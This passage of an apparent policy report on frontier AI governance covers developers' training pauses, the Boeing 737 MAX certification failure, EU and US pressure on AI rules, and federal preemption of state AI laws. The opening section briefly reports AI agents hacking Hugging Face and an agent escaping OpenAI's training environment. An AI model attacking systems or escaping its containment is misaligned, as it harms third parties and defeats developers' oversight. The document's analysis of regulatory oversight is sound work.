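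No law required any of these pauses, and SB 53 does not oblige developers to stop training. The threat of enforcement may have contributed, since the Commission had just gained its enforcement powers and the EU code requires companies to hold back a model with unacceptable risk. But OpenAI has said nothing about the pauses that suggests a regulator demanded them.

OpenAI's own policy partly explains why it stopped work on Astra. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development, so the company did roughly what it had committed to do. A voluntary policy can therefore influence a company under competitive pressure. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules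 after AI agents hacked startup*.

The incidents probably mattered more than either law or policy. Engineers could now see a danger that had only been predicted, and each company stopped roughly the kind of work that had gone wrong. It is hard to separate concern about that danger from concern about reputation, because the attack on Hugging Face was public and damaging. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the attack. The September halt is better evidence of concern about the danger itself, since the escape happened inside the company's own training system. By then, though, OpenAI also knew that another public failure would be very damaging.

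The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical, and it released other GPT-6.1 models after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same month as OpenAI, so each risked losing less ground to the other. The pauses are therefore evidence that developers will give up several weeks after an alarming failure, but not that one would give up several months while a competitor moved ahead.

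OpenAI doubts that companies can stay cautious on their own. On 30 November it called for shared safety thresholds, partly so that cautious companies wouldn't suffer commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). It said it had made its September pause despite competitive losses. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its pledge.

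### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' employees do part of the regulator's work. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes how this arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet. When American Airlines prepared to buy from Airbus the next summer, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In its final form, MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor.

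Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new plane without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

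A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among those who agreed to this. The FAA relied on many such employees, whom Boeing paid and managed, to check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also failed to tell the FAA that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

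On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the plane's MCAS software, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids manufacturers to interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review certain new design features itself before it can delegate that review. Congress kept delegation, a practice many experts considered sound. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation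 Department had found the certification system effective, though the committee recommended improvements. But a panel created by the act found in 2024 that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work could still face retaliation, for example through decisions about their pay.

### What carries over to AI

The pressures at Boeing resemble those on AI developers. Boeing set its schedule in response to a competitor's product and had a financial reason to describe a new feature as minor, and the regulator depended on the company for test results. Competition weakened oversight without any change to the safety standards. A developer under SB 53 makes a similar choice when it decides whether a change to its framework is "material" or whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

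The case also shows that self-interest may not be enough to make a company's managers cautious. By January 2020, Boeing expected the crashes and the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, far more than simulator training would have. An AI company's fear for its reputation could also fail to make it cautious if the people who set its schedule think an accident is unlikely.

In other respects, AI oversight starts out weaker than aviation oversight. Boeing's employees checked designs against federal standards that the company couldn't rewrite, and those acting for the FAA had a legal duty to the agency. An AI developer's safety staff normally work only for the developer, and in California the developer also writes the standard. Aircraft makers had also learned from decades of crashes, which independent investigators used flight recorders to explain, whereas AI developers and regulators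 have had only a few serious incidents to study.

The FAA also controlled whether the plane could fly. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected the software. SB 53 does not give California a similar power to withhold or withdraw approval.

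## Pressure from foreign governments

Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which made it harder for the FAA to keep the planes flying. Foreign governments can also push another country to weaken its rules, especially when those rules apply to the foreign governments' own companies. Most frontier AI developers are American, so other countries' AI laws mainly regulate American companies, and the US government has objected to several of these laws.

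These objections are sometimes fair, and the public loses little when a government drops a rule that singles out foreign companies without protecting anyone. ITIF points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act placed its strictest duties on five American companies and only one Chinese service. It adds that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's data protection law, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. But the 10% figure understates how much business American companies do in Europe, because many of them serve Europeans through subsidiaries in Ireland.

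### How one government presses another

A foreign government that opposes an AI rule can threaten tariffs on exporters that have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose a country's AI safety test prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year, and a larger country threatens a tariff that would cost its exporters $3 billion a year. If dropping the test would cut the chance of the tariff from 60% to 10%, the country would save an expected $1.5 billion, more than the test does, and should consider giving in. If the chance would fall only to 40%, it would save $600 million and should keep the test. The threat works only if the target believes that the larger country will stop once the test is dropped. Good evidence that a tariff threat succeeded would be a dated demand naming the rule, a quick retreat, and no other event that explains the retreat.

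Governments can also attach conditions about another country's AI rules to trade talks. A clause about a rule in the signed agreement would be strong evidence that the pressure worked, but such clauses are often vague. In August 2025 the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and each side could decide for itself which barriers were unjustified.

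A country that makes essential technology can threaten to withhold it. On 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with both tariffs and limits on chip exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's best models had a different purpose, but it showed how quickly the US government could act. Proving that a threat to withhold technology changed a rule would require evidence that officials feared losing the technology in particular, since such threats usually come with threats of tariffs.

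Threats to withdraw security cooperation are the hardest to study because governments discuss defence in private. JD Vance made one publicly in September 2024, as a candidate for vice president, when he suggested that American support for NATO should depend on how Europe treated Elon Musk's social network, X. Without official records, the best evidence might come from comparing countries that rely on American protection with similar countries that don't.

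Diplomatic persuasion does not involve the threat of a penalty. One sign that it had worked would be that officials accepted an argument they had previously rejected, and did so when no threat was pending. A government that changes its mind because the argument is good may end up with a better rule.

### What the EU changed

The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI separately from the models behind them. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, policing and medical devices, must manage the risks and meet requirements for data, accuracy and human supervision. Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models, including those from frontier developers.

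The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, known as the AI omnibus because it amends many parts of the AI Act at once. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the European Parliament adopted its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council, which represents those governments, approved it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

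| | Original act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
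| Systems in a high-risk field that their maker judges harmless | Maker must register them | No registration | Maker must register them, with less information |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage companies to improve it | Companies must support it, but needn't guarantee any level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
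| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | From 2 August 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to begin as soon as companies had standards to follow. Parliament preferred fixed dates because they are more predictable for companies. The final law uses the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the duties can no longer begin earlier, even if the standards are ready.

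Some systems may escape the high-risk duties for much longer, because the duties don't cover a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), selling a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, told Soares (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026) that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the act indefinitely. The original act contained the same kind of exemption, but companies now have 16 more months to use it. Companies update software often, so how many systems stay exempt depends on which updates regulators consider significant.

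The omnibus changed the rules for frontier developers much less. Their duties remained, and the Commission's AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can request information about these products, inspect the company's premises and impose fines. However, legislators removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice formal legal approval, reasoning that the codes had limited legal effect. Companies can still use an adequate code to show that they comply.

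The omnibus temporarily reduced protection for high-risk uses, but it kept the existing duties for frontier developers and strengthened supervision of those developers in some respects. Any explanation of why the EU changed the act has to account for both results.

### Late standards and unready authorities

Legislators' official reasons for the delay were that technical standards telling companies in detail how to comply with the law were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce it. They argued that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. Taylor Wessing similarly argues that companies can't easily comply when they don't know what compliance requires.

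These reasons fit the pattern of the changes well. The Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models itself, so it didn't have to wait for national authorities, and a code of practice for those models had existed since July 2025. The duties for high-risk uses had no such code and had to wait for national authorities.

Late standards explain only part of the proposal. A company doesn't need a technical standard to register a system in a database or teach its staff about AI. The EU's data protection authorities opposed dropping either duty, and the legislators restored the registration duty in a simpler form. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission tied the proposal to a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. It estimated that the wider digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, would save companies up to €5 billion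 by 2029, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

### What European and American companies wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's lobbying papers. The two groups campaign against corporate influence, but they quote the papers directly. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope, whose members include large American technology companies, asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards were ready. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act. Digital companies' annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

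More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, also sought a delay. In July 2025 they signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. According to Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Germany's government pressed for exemptions for industrial AI because manufacturers such as Siemens already had to follow product safety rules. The final law moved machinery out of the act's main high-risk rules and into a separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI safety requirements by August 2028. German industry seems to have influenced this part of the omnibus more than Washington did.

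According to Soares, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of the Commission's lobbying meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) gives the same percentages but credits the news outlet Table.Media. It describes the figures as covering commissioners' offices in general, so they probably include many meetings that had nothing to do with AI. NGOs' share had been 22% during the previous Commission. American companies had more meetings than German or French ones.

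Corporate Europe Observatory later published a separate count of meetings for 13 commissioners, which The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) summarises. Business groups had 84% of the meetings, and civil society groups had 7.8%. Both counts support the complaint that officials heard much more from business than from its critics. Like other counts of lobbying, they are weaker evidence of whether companies changed the law. They also group together businesses that may want different things, such as a German carmaker and an American AI developer.

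### What Washington demanded

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance told foreign leaders that tightening rules on American technology companies was a "terrible mistake". "America cannot and will not accept that", he said, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) reports that his main targets were the EU's rules for social media and AI. His demand was general, and he didn't ask for the delay that the EU adopted 17 months later.

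In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the code that July, and a spokesman said there would be no pause in applying the AI Act. Four months later, the Commission proposed pausing the act's rules for high-risk uses.

The change of position came after Trump's August threat of tariffs and chip restrictions, which makes American influence plausible. In early November the Financial Times cited a senior EU official who said that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the act with the Trump administration. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already said in June that the EU might postpone parts of the act if standards weren't ready. If the Commission meant the omnibus as a concession to Washington, it evidently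 wasn't enough for Lutnick, who was in Brussels on 24 November, five days after the proposal, offering relief from steel and aluminium tariffs in return for changes to the EU's digital rules.

| Documented demand | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole AI Act | Meta | The EU delayed the high-risk duties but kept those for general-purpose models |
| Start the high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready | CCIA and DigitalEurope | The EU set fixed dates that apply even if standards are late |
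| Abolish the registration of AI systems | DigitalEurope | The EU kept registration but asked for less information |
| Exempt industrial AI | Germany | The EU moved machinery into a separate law but kept other products, such as medical devices, in the act |
| Oppose the code for general-purpose models | US government | The Commission published the code |

The US government's clearest demand about frontier AI therefore failed. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to delay other duties, or affected when it made its proposal, but this is an inference. The problems with standards and national authorities would have been enough to justify a delay, and European companies also wanted one.

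Companies may have won their most important concessions before the EU's AI Act became law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that technology companies weakened the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, during 36 hours of final negotiations. If so, the 2026 omnibus amendments left in place a standard that lobbying had already lowered. That is a reason to think the original duties were too weak, but it doesn't mean the amendments weakened them further.

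### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August, when it was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The office can evaluate models, demand documents, order corrections and fine companies (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

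In late August the office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and mainly concerned copyright. Arab 48, however, reports that the replies of more than 30 companies concerned safety and security. If Mondaq is right, far fewer companies may have faced safety questions.

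The safety requests followed the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Doing its own tests would make it less dependent on developers' results, though it would still need access to their models.

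In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December there was no public sign that it had fined a frontier developer under the act or found one in breach. Four months is a short time for such a case, and developers have a transition period for models released before August 2025. On 2 December, when the ban on AI-generated sexual images took effect, the Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create such images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

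The Commission has also kept fining American companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, even though similar fines had angered Trump. This is good evidence that American threats have not stopped it from enforcing digital rules. The AI Act's safety duties have not yet been tested in this way.

### The missing British bill

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It again promised to seek suitable legislation in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. By December 2026, no such bill had appeared.

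The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had postponed the bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. Earlier that month Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. The British government said it had its own concerns about how the declaration dealt with national security and global governance.

Other facts suggest a domestic explanation. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, so they missed their own deadline before Trump took office. They also worried that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright and would take at least another year. Musicians, publishers and AI companies were then fighting over whether developers could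 train models on copyrighted work, and the dispute had already delayed another bill in Parliament.

There is no public record of the United States asking Britain to drop its frontier AI bill. The recorded American demands concern other British rules. In December 2025 Washington suspended a technology agreement with Britain, and press reports linked the decision to food standards and Britain's tax on large digital companies. British ministers may have anticipated an objection to the bill, but there would be little evidence if they had. Britain also had no binding frontier AI rules to lose, and its AI Security Institute has kept testing models with developers' consent. Its existing oversight therefore remains, though it has missed a chance to strengthen it.

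### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave way to an American threat within two days. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. American companies would have paid most of the tax. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over it, and on 29 June Canada's government said it would rescind the tax. The finance ministry publicly linked the decision to the trade talks, which then resumed.

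This is a much clearer case of a successful trade threat than the EU's omnibus. Trump named the measure and the penalty, Canada backed down almost at once, and its government confirmed the reason. But giving up the tax didn't secure Canada a stable trade relationship. In October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario that criticised tariffs.

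The Canadian tax was a revenue measure unrelated to AI safety, so the case shows only that the United States can force a close trading partner to drop a digital policy. Canada's proposed AI law failed for a different reason: it died in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The tax case is also a poor guide to how the EU would respond to a similar threat against its frontier AI rules. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and faced the threat alone, whereas the EU negotiates for 27 countries and has a much larger market of its own.

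### The supervision of investment banks, 2004 to 2008

Foreign rules can also push a government to add oversight, though that oversight may be weak. In 2002 the EU adopted a directive on financial conglomerates, groups that combine businesses such as banking, insurance and securities trading. A foreign group operating in the EU needed a home regulator that supervised the whole group to a standard equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise, European authorities could impose their own controls or make the group set up a separate European holding company.

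This was a problem for the five largest American investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their brokerage businesses but had no general authority over their parent companies. In April 2004 it created a voluntary programme in which a parent company agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, the brokerage business could use the bank's own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed to absorb losses. The SEC estimated that these models would cut brokers' required deductions from capital by about 40% on average.

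European authorities accepted the programme as broadly equivalent to their own. The United States had nominally gained a new form of oversight, but the SEC assigned very few people to it and could not make a bank take part. In March 2008 Bear Stearns nearly collapsed and was sold to JPMorgan Chase, although it had met the programme's capital requirements. The SEC's inspector general later found that officials had seen many warning signs at the bank, including its heavy exposure to mortgage securities, and had done too little about them.

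In September 2008 Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale, and the remaining two banks put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September, saying recent months had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

There is better evidence that regulators failed to act on warning signs than that the new capital rule caused the banks' heavy borrowing, as many critics claimed. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some of the five banks had borrowed as heavily relative to their capital in 1998, before the rule. A government that accepted another country's AI tests as equivalent to its own would face the same difficulty, because it couldn't tell from the existence of a testing programme whether the examiners could make a developer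 fix the problems they found.

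## Federal override of state laws in the United States

American states also face pressure from the federal government, which can override their laws, a power known as preemption. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because Congress has passed no statute on it, so most of the binding duties on developers come from California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had cancelled those states' laws in December 2026 without replacing them, developers would still have had to obey general laws on, for example, fraud and negligence, and the EU's rules for models they sell in Europe. But no American law would have required them to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident.

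### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which kinds of law it overrides. Courts can also find that Congress implicitly preempted a state law if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Preemption always requires a federal law, which is an obstacle for a president who wants to get rid of California's SB 53, because there is no federal frontier AI law for it to conflict with.

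Preemption varies in severity. Suppose Congress requires developers to report incidents within ten days, while New York requires a report within 72 hours and another state allows 30 days. If Congress bars states from setting their own rules, the deadline is ten days everywhere. Under floor preemption, New York keeps its 72-hour deadline and only the 30-day rule is overridden. A moratorium is more severe than either, since it suspends the states' deadlines without setting a federal one.

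### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule point first to the cost of complying with many different laws. Suppose one state's frontier law costs a developer $10 million a year. If the other 49 states pass nearly identical laws, the extra filings might cost $200,000 per state, for a total of about $20 million. If those states instead write their own definitions and tests, and each adds $4 million, the total is $206 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could pay either sum, but $206 million is about a third of the revenue of a company that brings in $600 million. A single federal law might give the public the same protection for $10 million.

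The cost therefore depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. The three existing frontier laws are fairly similar, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. Other AI laws are less compatible. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. He also warned that smaller businesses might withdraw services from some states, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

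CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those laws concern how people use AI. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the country would gain by removing three laws that apply to a few developers.

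States also have less expertise than the federal government. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and few states could hire their own team to test models. A catastrophe that starts with a company in California could hurt people in all fifty states, most of whom can't vote in California. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) doubts that existing federal agencies have the expertise or coordination they need.

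Congress may also have a reason to act soon. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). By the time Congress acts, companies will have built their procedures around those laws, and officials will have jobs enforcing them.

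All of this supports a federal law that protects people at least as well as the state laws do. It is a much weaker argument for removing the state laws before writing the federal one. Schruers himself said in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective".

### The moratorium of 2025

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried to override or discourage state AI laws in several ways.

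| Measure | Legal force | Effect on state frontier laws by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would have bound the states, but the Senate removed it from the bill | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Binds federal agencies, not states | No court ruling against a state law; may have discouraged new bills |
| White House letter on Utah's HB 286, February 2026 | None | The bill died |
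| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | None; a recommendation to Congress | None directly |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, July 2026 | None while it is a proposal; a final version would not bind courts | None |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Would bind the states if it became law | None; one of its two main sponsors is rewriting it |

The broadest attempt to override state AI laws was a moratorium in a large budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states would risk losing funds if they regulated AI. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed at the end of June, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

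The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. After the compromise failed, even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove the moratorium. But the moratorium was so broad that it had also drawn opponents who had little interest in frontier AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated the compromise and then abandoned it, wanted to protect laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices.

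The Senate's vote against the moratorium left states free to create oversight of frontier AI, though none had a frontier AI law in force at the time. Less than three months later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which California could not have enforced until 2035 under the moratorium. A second attempt at preemption, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

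### An order, a letter and a framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme. An executive order instructs federal executive agencies, so it did not change the duties California imposes on developers. Governor Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law later that month.

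The task force can only ask courts to strike down a state law, and the two legal arguments mentioned in the order are difficult to make against the frontier laws. The first is that existing federal rules preempt the state law, which is hard to argue where no federal rules exist. The second is that the state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that affected farmers in other states, and a state safety law for AI models would raise a similar question.

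The administration could threaten to withhold money without winning a case against a state, but states could challenge that threat too, since Congress normally sets the conditions for federal funds. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as "stalled in the courts", although the obstacles it listed were mostly threats of lawsuits and objections from state attorneys general. Judging by the questions Broadband Breakfast raised for the next Congress, neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's legal theory had produced a court ruling on preemption by the end of November.

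The administration had more success with a letter. Fiefia's HB 286 would have made Utah the first Republican-led state with a frontier AI law. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed most duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue. Large developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to access.

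The bill cleared a Utah House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith says that Fiefia withdrew it, which could describe the same event if Fiefia saw that the Senate wouldn't pass it.

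The White House letter named the bill and preceded its failure, so pressure is a likely cause, though Utah's senators may have had doubts of their own. They also belonged to the president's party and had reason to avoid a public quarrel with him. But Republican voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's bill much. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Primaries can turn on many issues, so the result is not a clear measure of support for HB 286. He plans to introduce the bill again.

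In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed it, and EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework gave legislators an idea of what the president might sign, but it required nothing of the states.

### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

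Colorado is the best-known case of a state retreating, but it is less informative about frontier oversight than Utah. Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Many of its duties fell on the employers, lenders and others that used the systems. The Act did not require companies to find out whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

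Colorado officials also had doubts about the act before the federal pressure began. When Governor Jared Polis signed the original act in May 2024, he wrote that he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it. In August 2025, four months before the executive order, they postponed it until the end of June 2026. The lawsuits and the threat to Colorado's broadband money may have affected how much the legislature gave up in the replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, but they can't explain why it wanted to revise the act.

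Seven weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The executive order had required the commission to explain when a state law requiring developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. According to the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

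The argument is roughly that if a state forbids an AI system to produce results that disadvantage a protected group, the developer must change the system's answers to comply. If the original answers were accurate, the new ones may mislead customers. On this view, the developer can't obey the state without deceiving people, so the federal ban on deception prevails. Even if courts accept this argument, it would hardly affect SB 53, which doesn't tell developers what their models should answer. EPIC objected that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency only explains how it reads the law, so a judge would be free to disagree.

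### A federal bill with duties of its own

Unlike the moratorium, the bills of 2026 offered federal oversight in exchange for preemption. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Large developers would have needed independent audits every six months. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the draft would have given the federal testing body a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

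The draft's duties for developers would have expired with the freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to oppose the freeze. They predicted that the industry would use it in court against other state measures.

The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. The part about catastrophic risks became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. The table compares the state laws with the text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

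| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those with revenue above $500 million in a year | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over three years |
| Content of safety frameworks | Mostly the developer's choice | Must meet minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official sets |
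| Outside review | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly audit, and continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None without a court order | The Commerce Secretary can suspend its development or use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million a day per violation of the transparency, reporting or audit duties; $10 million a day per violation of an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |
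| Whistleblower protection | In California | None |

On paper, the federal bill is stronger than the state laws in most of these respects. A developer that failed for 30 days to report an incident could face a $30 million penalty, compared with $1 million for one violation under California's SB 53. A company that earned $60 million over three years while spending $1 billion on AI would be exempt from SB 53's main duties but subject to the bill's. The bill also treats a loss of control over a model as an incident even when nobody is hurt. It would probably have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, which California's narrower definition may not have covered.

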